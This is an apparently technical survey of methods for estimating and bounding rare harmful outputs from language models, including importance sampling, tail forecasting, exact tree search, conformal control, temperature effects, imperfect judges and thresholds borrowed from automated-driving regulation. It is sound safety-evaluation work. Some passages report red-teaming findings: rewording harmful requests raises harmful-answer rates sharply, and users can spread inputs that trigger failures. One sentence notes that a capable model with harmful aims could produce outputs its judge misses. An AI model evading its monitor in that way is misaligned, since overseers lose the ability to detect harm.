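With the original definition, the estimate was 3% too high. With the broadest, it was 58% too low, because the failure-prone version rarely wrote the milder stories that now counted. An evaluator who knows the definition has changed can choose a new failure-prone version and sample again. But the estimate can also be too low from the start, if the failure-prone version hardly ever produces a kind of failure that the judge would recognise.

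A partial safeguard is to draw half the samples from the original model and half from the failure-prone one. No weight can then exceed 2, which prevents the huge overestimates but does little to help find B. If 250 of the 500 samples are ordinary draws and none contains B, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2% on B's rate, the same as in an ordinary test of 250 draws.

### Following the promising texts

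Liu and colleagues propose an alternative called Weighted Ensemble, which samples only from the original model. The model starts many texts at once, each with an equal weight, and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to become severe. It then copies texts in the groups that seem more likely to become severe and drops some from the crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that end up severe.

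Suppose there are 100 unfinished texts, each with a weight of 0.01, and only one looks promising. The method might replace it with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keep 50 of the other 99 texts, each with a weight of 0.0198. If 5 of the 50 copies become severe and no other text does, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0002, or 0.1%.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how badly the method groups the texts, because every continuation comes from the original model. For the same reason, the samples remain usable if the definition of harm changes. In the story test, one version of the method gave 285 toxic stories per million under the broadest definition, close to the 289 from ordinary sampling. But poor grouping makes the estimates erratic. On another story prompt, where the rate was about 12 per million, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs.

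Liu and colleagues also tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging over five runs:

| Kind of request | 10,000 ordinary draws | Importance sampling | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Importance sampling was 31% and 44% too low in the first two categories and 129% too high in the third. These errors show the risk of choosing q badly more than they fairly test the method on rare events. In the first two categories, the failure-prone version gave harmful answers less often than the original model, so using it had no advantage. Ordinary sampling with the same total of 5,120 draws would typically have missed by 9%, 7% and 28%, about as good as Weighted Ensemble or better. The new method's advantage should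 appear at much lower rates, but even in the story test, with a rate of 12 per million, its best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

Related methods divide a rare event into less rare stages. If one output in a million is severe, an evaluator might define six levels of increasing severity, each reached by a tenth of the outputs that reached the level before. Estimating six probabilities of 10% takes far fewer samples than estimating a single probability of one in a million. This idea is called multilevel splitting, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts it to language models.

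The difficulty is finding a score that shows how close an unfinished text is to becoming severe. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the ideal score is the probability that the text will eventually become severe. Before the first token, this probability is the severe-output rate, so anyone who could calculate the ideal score would already know that rate. Training a model to predict this score is also hard, because a one-in-a-million event supplies about one example per million ordinary outputs.

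### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Importance sampling estimates the risk of one input at a time. A developer who has tested only a thousand inputs may also want to know how risky the worst of a hundred thousand user inputs will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

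One forecasting method finds, for each test query, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it. The forecast for the worst of n queries is the score that a share of 1/n should exceed, converted back into a probability.

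In the following example, the first two rows come from a test and the line supplies the rest:

| Number of queries, n | Risk that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The risks in the first two rows are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries rose tenfold. The forecast assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with every further tenfold increase.

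Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that sought information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the corresponding factor in brackets.

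| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 1.7 (47 times) | 2.4 (235 times) |
| Share of queries with a risk above a threshold | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 1.3 (19 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |

The log-normal fit does worse because ordinary queries, which make up most of the test, largely determine its shape. It also underestimated the risk of the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

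These errors are still large for a safety claim. The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the worst query's true risk 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The method gives no margin of error, and its forecasts are too low a third of the time, so they can't serve as upper bounds.

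Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular text, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the real risk. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error in forecasts for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* suggests estimating the probabilities with importance sampling, so that forecasts about harmful answers of any wording would take less computation.

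The third row of the table covers a risk that can be missed by looking only at the worst query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a severe output, the chance of at least one severe output is 63%.

All these forecasts assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the tested range. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual format that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line cannot reflect it. In the example above, the forecast would give the worst of 100,000 queries a 1.7% chance of failure, while the true chance would probably be 90%.

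Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also acknowledge that they checked forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, well short of the billions of queries a deployed model may receive.

### Adding up exact probabilities

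A language model's possible outputs form a tree. The root is the empty text, each branch adds one token, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. Adding up the probabilities of all severe texts would give the exact severe-output rate, but the tree is far too large to search completely. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens at each step, there are 10^50 possible ten-token texts.

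Nazeri and colleagues search the part of the tree that looks most likely to contain severe texts and add up the probabilities of those they find. The sum is a lower bound on the true rate, because any severe texts they miss could only add to it. A poor search lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it. They also assume that a text stays severe once it becomes severe, so they can count a whole branch as soon as its opening is severe.

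The table gives results for four prompts at a temperature of 1, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens. The search and ordinary sampling each had a budget of only 1,000 tokens, and ordinary sampling found no severe outputs. The upper bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson method.

| Model | Guaranteed lower bound | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2.3 × 10^−14 | 26% |
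| Llama-3.2-3B, first prompt | 4.3 × 10^−7 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, second prompt | 7.9 × 10^−10 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, third prompt | 1.8 × 10^−8 | 10.2% |

Each result applies to one prompt with one set of sampling settings. For at least three of the prompts, the judge was a short list of forbidden terms, so a text would count as harmful even if it mentioned a term only to warn against it.

The search also returns the severe texts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study of such outputs exploration, as opposed to estimating how often they occur. A developer can use the texts to correct the model even if the bound on their rate is very low.

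### Lower and upper bounds

A lower bound can refute a safety claim but never support one. The bound of 4.3 × 10^−7 for the first Llama prompt disproves claims that severe outputs never occur or occur less than once in ten million outputs, but it is compatible with a rate of either one in a million or 5%. If the search had found nothing, the lower bound would have been zero, which is a valid lower bound for every model. Only an upper bound can support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, and the upper bounds in the table are thousands of times too high for that.

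Searching the tree can also give an upper bound if the evaluator keeps track of the acceptable texts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) divides the total probability into texts that break a rule, texts that do not, and texts the search has not yet resolved. The true rate of violations is at least the probability of the rule-breaking texts and at most that probability plus the unresolved probability. If 1% of the probability belongs to severe texts, 60% to acceptable ones and 39% is unresolved, the severe-output rate is between 1% and 40%. Unlike a confidence bound, this range has no chance of missing the true rate.

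Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic replies of up to 32 tokens. They counted a prompt as safe if an automatic classifier labeled at most 10% of the replies toxic.

| Model | Average bounds on toxic replies | Prompts proved risky | Prompts proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9–32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21–43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
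| Qwen2.5-14B | 61–100% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68–97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76–98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The search took about two minutes per prompt. Across the models, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as did a method that sampled replies at random and added up their exact probabilities.

Proving that a prompt produces severe outputs less than 10% of the time is much easier than proving that it does so less than once in a million. The stricter proof requires a search to show that acceptable texts account for all but a millionth of the total probability. The effort grows quickly with length. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely text has a probability of 3.4% at 32 tokens, but only about 10^−23 at 500 tokens. At 500 tokens, no practical search could cover even 1% of the total probability.

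Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always extending the most likely unresolved text resolves every text above a given probability with the least computation. Their method already uses this search order, so a better one would not remove this obstacle.

They also combine exact bounds for individual prompts with a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of prompts that are risky. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, at least 42% of the prompts in the chosen distribution were risky for each model, with 95% confidence. The 42% figure is again a lower bound, because undecided prompts count as not risky.

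### Conformal control of tail risk

Conformal methods provide an upper limit in a different way, by adjusting a system until its risk is acceptable. The system needs a setting that makes it more or less cautious, such as the score at which a filter blocks an output. The developer collects n calibration cases and records the loss in each, from 0 to 1, at every setting. Standard conformal risk control then chooses the least cautious setting for which

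(sum of the n losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen limit. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case has the largest possible loss. The guarantee is that the expected loss in the next case is at most α.

If the loss is 1 for a severe output and 0 for any other, the expected loss is the severe-output rate. A limit of one in a million then requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, even if none of them is severe, so conformal control still needs large samples for rare events. It needs fewer than the three million clean draws required for a 95% confidence bound because its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and the rate after one particular calibration may exceed the limit.

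*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method from the expected loss to CVaR, the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 1%. This is useful if severe outputs differ in how much harm they do. If the loss is only 0 or 1, limiting CVaR is equivalent to limiting the rate of severe outputs. For example, keeping the average of the worst 1% of losses below 0.1 is the same as keeping the severe-output rate below 0.1%.

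The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A filter that blocks harmful text satisfies this assumption, but the assumption may fail if blocking an answer can itself do harm, for instance by withholding urgent medical advice. The second is that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption fails if users start asking different questions after calibration, or if attackers look for inputs that the filter misses.

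*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) aims to control CVaR without assuming exchangeability. Its online method updates the system as new losses arrive, and the paper gives guarantees even for data that change over time or are chosen by an adversary. It also notes that the events that determine CVaR occur least often. A method that learns from losses can respond to a new kind of severe output only after one has occurred and been recognised as severe.

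## Does a safety result at one temperature hold at another?

A bound on the rate of severe outputs holds only at the temperature used in the test, unless the evaluator can calculate how the probability of each severe output changes with temperature. Some severe outputs become hundreds of times more frequent when the temperature rises slightly, and others become more frequent when it falls.

### Which way the rate moves

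Suppose a model chooses between an acceptable option and a severe one, and the severe option has probability 1 in 10,000 at T = 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of the severe option to the power 1/T. Its probability is about 2 in a million at T = 0.7 and about 8 in 10,000 at T = 1.3, which is more than 400 times the probability at T = 0.7.

An evaluator who draws 30,000 outputs at T = 0.7 has a 94% chance of seeing no severe output and can then report an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the severe-output rate. The same number of draws at T = 1.3 would contain about 25 severe outputs. If the model chose between only two options, the evaluator could convert the bound to other temperatures. A rate of 1 in 10,000 at T = 0.7 would correspond to 0.16% at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 1.3. The converted bound would be valid, but 70 times weaker at T = 1.3.

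If a model has two possible outputs and the severe one is more likely, lowering the temperature makes the severe one more frequent. A severe output with a probability of 60% at T = 1 has a probability of 64% at T = 0.7, and at T = 0 the model always produces it.

In a long text, this effect can be far larger. Suppose that a model has memorised a patient's medical record of 100 tokens. At each step, the record's next token is the most likely one, with a probability of 91.2%, and there is one alternative. The model then recites the whole record once in 10,000 outputs at T = 1, exactly as often as it picked the severe option in the first example. The two rates move in opposite directions:

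| Severe output | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unlikely token | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 100 likely tokens in a row | 3.1% | 0.01% | 0.00002% |

At a single sampling step, lowering the temperature slightly makes a token more frequent if its log probability at T = 1 is above the average for tokens sampled at the current temperature, and less frequent if it is below. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the rate of unsafe outputs at T = 1 alone whether a lower temperature would be safer.

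### Measurements at more than one temperature

Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to one prompt from one model at two temperatures. They found no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. This fits the first row of the table but is weak evidence. If both tests had the same number of draws and the same true rate of harmful outputs, all four would come from the higher temperature about 6% of the time.

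The search for severe texts also gave guaranteed lower bounds on their rate at several temperatures. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens, the bound was 1.3 in a million at T = 0.4 and 1.8 in 100 million at T = 1. Each bound depends on which texts a short search happened to find, so the difference doesn't show that the rate falls as the temperature rises. But each bound is valid at its own temperature, so lowering the temperature to 0.4 does not bring the rate for this prompt below one in a million.

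*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, with sampling 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
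| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A good greedy result does not rule out harmful answers at T = 1. But the comparison changes the number of answers as well as the temperature. If 1 in 10,000 answers to a request is harmful at T = 1, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A user who asks only once at T = 1 might still face no more risk than one who asks under greedy decoding. To isolate the effect of temperature, an evaluator would compare the greedy column with the share of harmful answers among all 3.13 million answers at T = 1.

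*The Instability of Safety* describes an experiment with the same number of answers at each temperature. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts from two public collections. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 70,080 answers. A language model judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

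| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

On average, this share rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1.0. Across all 20 answers, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model.

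A single test also became less reliable at higher temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, one answer disagreed with the majority label of the five answers at the same temperature on 1.3% of prompts at T = 0 and 9.7% at T = 1.0. It disagreed with the majority of all 20 answers on 7.5% of prompts. The single-temperature figures somewhat underestimate the error rate because the single answer was one of the five that determined the majority. The low figure at T = 0 shows only that greedy answers tend to agree with each other, and is not evidence about the answers at T = 1.0.

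More frequent label changes did not mean more harm. Full compliance was least common at T = 1.0, where it made up 3.0% of answers. The paper suggests that some answers at this temperature were too incoherent to help with the request. Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as refusal reduces the average share of prompts whose label changed across all 20 answers from 24.9% to 11.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, while the 15 prompts about self-harm were almost perfectly stable.

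If incoherent outputs become common enough, raising the temperature first increases the rate of severe outputs and then reduces it. Suppose that at T = 1 a model refuses 55% of the time, gives a severe answer 5% of the time, and otherwise produces one of 400 kinds of nonsense, each with a probability of 0.1%. The probability of the severe answer is 0.8% at T = 0.5 and 1.6% at T = 2. An evaluator who tested only T = 0.5 and T = 2 would miss the higher rate at T = 1.

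Rare failures can also become more common without a visible change in average accuracy. In Grover's arithmetic tests, the accuracy of the two models trained to follow instructions hardly changed with temperature. But each accuracy figure above T = 0 came from 960 answers. If a failure's rate rose from 2 in a million to 8 in 10,000, it would still be expected less than once in a sample of that size. For the third model, the kinds of failure changed as well. Under greedy decoding, nearly all were unwanted extra text, while at higher temperatures some answers contained invented steps or were refusals.

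### Why greedy decoding does not remove rare failures

Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to a given input, so the severe-output rate for that input is either 0 or 100%. A low overall rate then means that few inputs produce severe outputs. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy rate of 1.6% corresponds to 5 of the 313 requests, and a user who sends one of these five gets a harmful answer every time.

Suppose greedy decoding gives a severe answer to one input in 10,000, and a million users each ask a different question. About 100 of them get a severe answer. A model that samples its answers, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe answer to each question, would give severe answers to the same number of users on average. The greedy model fails on the same questions each time, so its failures are easier for an attacker to exploit once someone has found them.

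Under greedy decoding, repeating an input adds no information, so the rule of three applies to the number of different inputs. To claim that fewer than one input in a million gets a severe answer, an evaluator needs about three million different inputs, drawn at random from those that users will send, none of which gets a severe answer. A few hundred harmful prompts can't support such a claim, however many times each is run.

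The method has an advantage when the possible inputs are few and known in advance. If a company lets customers choose from 500 fixed questions, it can check all 500 greedy answers and know which are severe. It can also reproduce every failure it finds, which makes the failure easier to correct.

This advantage depends on the model giving the same answer each time, which it may not do in practice. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama-3.1-8B's five greedy answers were identical for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B's for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding in the calculations, which can vary with the other requests the hardware is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

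The label changes at T = 0 come from both the model and the judge, which gave mixed labels to identical greedy answers for 9 of 154 Qwen2.5-7B prompts and 1 of 643 Llama-3.1-8B prompts. Repeated greedy answers are not reliably identical, but they are not independent either, so an evaluator should still count them as one draw.

### Reweighting logged outputs

An evaluator who has recorded outputs at one temperature can sometimes use importance sampling to estimate the rate of severe outputs at another without drawing new samples. The evaluator weights each severe output by its probability at the new temperature divided by its probability at the tested one.

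In the earlier example with two options, suppose that a million draws at T = 1 contain 100 severe outputs. To estimate the rate at T = 1.3, each severe output gets a weight of 8.4, which gives 8.4 in 10,000. For T = 0.7, the weight is 0.019 and the estimated rate is 1.9 in a million. Both estimates have a relative standard error of about 10%. Measuring the lower rate as precisely with draws at T = 0.7 would take about 52 million draws, so testing at a higher temperature can be an efficient way to study a lower one.

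In the other direction, a million draws at T = 0.7 would contain about two severe outputs, each weighted by 434 to estimate the rate at T = 1.3. About 14% of such tests would contain no severe outputs and so give an estimate of zero.

Reweighting is harder for longer texts, and it cannot account for severe outputs that the tested settings never produce. Greedy answers therefore cannot be reweighted, because greedy decoding gives every other output a probability of zero. Outputs drawn with a cut-off rule cannot be reweighted either if the new settings allow tokens that the rule excluded.

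To convert a token's probability to a new temperature, the evaluator also needs the probabilities of all the other tokens the model could have chosen at that step. A log of the chosen tokens and their probabilities does not contain these, but if the model is open-weight, the evaluator can calculate them by running the recorded texts through it again.

Even with complete records, the weights can become too uneven to use. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at every step, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an evaluator wants to use outputs logged at T = 1 to estimate results at T = 1.3. The effective sample size, a standard measure, gives the number of new draws at T = 1.3 that the logged outputs are equivalent to. For a million logged outputs, it is about 34,000 if the texts have 100 tokens and less than one if they have 500.

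The evaluator can reduce this problem if, as Nazeri and colleagues assume, a text stays severe once it becomes severe. The weight then only has to include the tokens up to the point where the judge can decide whether the text is severe. If that point always comes within 20 tokens, the logged outputs in the example keep about half their value.

Reweighting doesn't help when a test finds no severe outputs, because the estimate is then zero at every temperature. Converting the upper bound to another temperature would require a limit on the weight of any severe output the model could produce. In the two-option example, the weight from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3 is known to be 434. Long texts have no useful limit. Going from T = 1 to T = 1.3, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can multiply the weight by 8.4, and ten such tokens can multiply it by more than a billion.

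### Who sets the temperature?

Several recent models no longer let users choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the "none" setting. The same rule covers log probabilities, so outsiders also can't reweight recorded answers from these two models.

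Anthropic rejects requests that set a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), such requests can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any temperature.

| Model | Can users set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
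| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Requests that set it can fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Yes |

An evaluator also has to check that the temperature setting took effect. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. An evaluator who sent it the same prompts at four temperature settings would get four sets of answers generated at the same temperature, and might conclude that the model's safety does not depend on temperature.

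If users can't change the temperature, an evaluator can test the model through the same interface without knowing its value. The bound holds as long as the company keeps its settings. The evaluator must also specify any setting that users can still change, such as reasoning effort. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that a request without an effort level now runs at medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high, and that the newer model tends to think more at a given level. A developer who leaves the effort level unset therefore gets a different level after switching models, and needs a new test.

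If users can choose the temperature, a claim that covers every user has to hold at the worst temperature they can select. The evaluator can test several temperatures and divide the 5% error probability among them. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000 for each of five temperatures takes about 230,000 clean draws in total, compared with 30,000 for one temperature. The rate could still be higher at temperatures between the tested ones, but a developer can prevent users from selecting those by offering only the five tested values.

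Alternatively, the evaluator can draw the temperature for each test at random from the values users actually choose. The rule of three then bounds the average rate over all requests with no extra draws, but the average can obscure a dangerously high rate at one setting. In the two-option example, where 1% of outputs at T = 2 are severe, suppose that 99% of requests use T = 0.7 and 1% use T = 2. The average rate is about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from T = 2.

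An average over ordinary requests is especially misleading if some users want severe outputs, since they can pick the temperature most likely to produce them and keep trying. In the same example, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 0.2% chance of getting at least one severe output at T = 0.7 and a 57% chance at T = 1.3.

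## What else must a claim of acceptability state?

An upper bound on the rate of severe outputs does not by itself limit harm, so a developer who calls a system acceptable also has to state what counts as severe, how much harm one severe output does, and how many outputs the system will produce. The claim needs a threshold for total harm and someone entitled to set it. It also depends on which users it covers and how often the judge makes mistakes.

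### From a rate to a number of events

If a system produces N outputs and each is severe with probability p, the expected number of severe outputs is N·p. If the outputs are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Outputs per day | Expected severe outputs per day | Chance of at least one that day | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
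| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 365 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% | 365,000 |

The last row is realistic, since Jones and colleagues put the use of deployed language models at billions of queries a day.

The 63% assumes that failures occur independently. If a single fault caused 365 failures on one day of the year and none on the others, the average would still be one a day. A hospital or an emergency service might cope with one failure a day but not with 365 at once, so a threshold may have to limit both the total number of failures and the number that can happen together.

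Severe outputs also differ in how much harm they do. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates a vehicle's risk by multiplying each driving scenario's frequency by the probability and consequences of a crash in that scenario, then adding the results. The same calculation works for other systems. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses a 50-euro refund once in 10,000 outputs, and once in a million outputs it deletes a business customer's records, which costs 20,000 euros. The refusals cost half a cent per output on average and the deletions cost two cents, so the rarer failure does four times as much harm.

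A claim of acceptability must state how it defines severity, because a rate means little without that definition. In the story test by Liu and colleagues, a broader definition of toxicity raised the rate more than sixfold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a judge that gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. These scores describe the text of an answer, so an evaluator would also need to know how often people act on such answers to estimate how much harm follows.

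### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss severe outputs and can flag acceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of severe outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it lets pass. If the true rate is p, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A judge that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of acceptable outputs cannot by itself confirm a severe-failure rate of one in a million, even if it catches every severe output. It would flag 0.1% of outputs if the model never failed and 0.1001% if the model failed once in a million outputs. Among three million outputs, the judge would flag about 3,000 acceptable ones, give or take 55, and three severe ones. Even an evaluator who knew the false-alarm rate exactly and subtracted it would typically get an upper bound on the severe-failure rate of only about one in 33,000. Measuring the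 false-alarm rate with a standard error of one in a million would take a billion correctly labeled acceptable outputs.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models that label rule-breaking content. When violations are rare, false alarms cause most of the error, because their effect is proportional to the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate of violations. In the example above, that ratio is 1,000.

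Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the classic correction according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 0.12% of outputs, the corrected rate is 0.025%. But if the specificity is really 99.88%, the corrected rate is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge does little better than chance, because the correction's denominator is then small.

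For rare failures, it is usually better to have people reread everything the judge flags. Three thousand outputs are few enough to reread, and careful readers can remove the false alarms, though this does not recover severe outputs that the judge missed. If the judge misses one in five severe outputs, each draw reveals one with probability 0.8p, so the rule of three limits 0.8p to 3/n. The bound on p is then 3.75/n, which is 25% higher than with a perfect judge.

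*Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out transactions, reports that a judge detected only about 20% of the known failure patterns. If the judge also missed 80% of individual failures, which the paper did not measure, the bound would be 15/n. In one test the judge flagged nothing, and the paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true failure rate without independent human data. This is correct as long as the judge's sensitivity is unknown, because a judge that never flags anything would give the same result.

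An evaluator can use human-labelled failures to put a lower bound on the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 16 of 20 known severe outputs, its sensitivity is at least 60% with 95% confidence, and the bound on p becomes 5/n. Either bound could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%.

The known failures must also resemble the ones that occur in use, because a judge may catch crude insults but miss dangerous advice in polite language. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* warns that a capable model with harmful aims could produce behaviour that its judge does not detect. The sensitivity measured on older failures would then be too high an estimate.

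### Reworded requests and users who search for failures

The same paper's finding that harmless rewording can change a request's risk by orders of magnitude comes from an experiment with another language model, Grok-3, which produced 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The instructions asked for ordinary rewordings, as if different users had put the same question, and not for attempts to trick the model. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probabilities of a harmful answer were:

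| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^−4 | 45% |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording changes the risk less. The two lowest estimates are too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. But the high rates are easy to check, and ordinary samples from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers much sooner.

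Sending the original request to Phi-4 25 times gives a 0.002% chance of getting a harmful answer, while trying each of the 25 rewordings once gives a chance of at least 19%. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have missed almost all of this risk, no matter how many samples they drew.

Testing many wordings helps with ordinary users, but not with those who look for failures on purpose. A bound on an average rate holds only for the tested mix of inputs, and these users change the mix. Suppose one input makes up one in a million requests and always produces a severe output, and no other input ever does. If a user posts that input online and 1,000 of the next day's million requests are copies of it, the rate of severe outputs rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, although the model has not changed. In general, the rate can rise by as much as the largest factor by which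 any input becomes more common, and users who search for failures can make a very rare input common.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also used 30% of its 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. The random split would have put rewordings of most requests in both groups, and nobody chose the second group for its success against the model. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new users who resemble the old ones, a resemblance that Jones and colleagues also assume in their forecasts. They suggest that data from a beta test can bring the test inputs closer to real ones, but this does not work if use changes later.

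A claim that covers users who search for severe outputs has to describe their effort instead of an average rate. For example, a developer could report that 20 specialists, each with 1,000 attempts and the same access as a customer, found no severe output. This is evidence about users of similar skill and patience, but it does not give the probability that the next user will find one, because that user may know a method that the specialists did not.

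### How driving regulators and developers set limits

Regulators of automated driving define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10^−7 per hour), based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

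A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would cause between three and four deaths a year at this rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. A test fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years.

Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, therefore describes indirect methods. A manufacturer can simulate dangerous scenarios and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs on the road. It can also break a failure down into parts. Suppose a crash requires two independent faults in the same hour, each with a probability of about 1 in 3,200. The faults then occur together about once in ten million hours, but testing each one separately takes only about 9,600 fault-free hours. This calculation depends on the faults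 being independent, so it does not hold if fog causes both at once.

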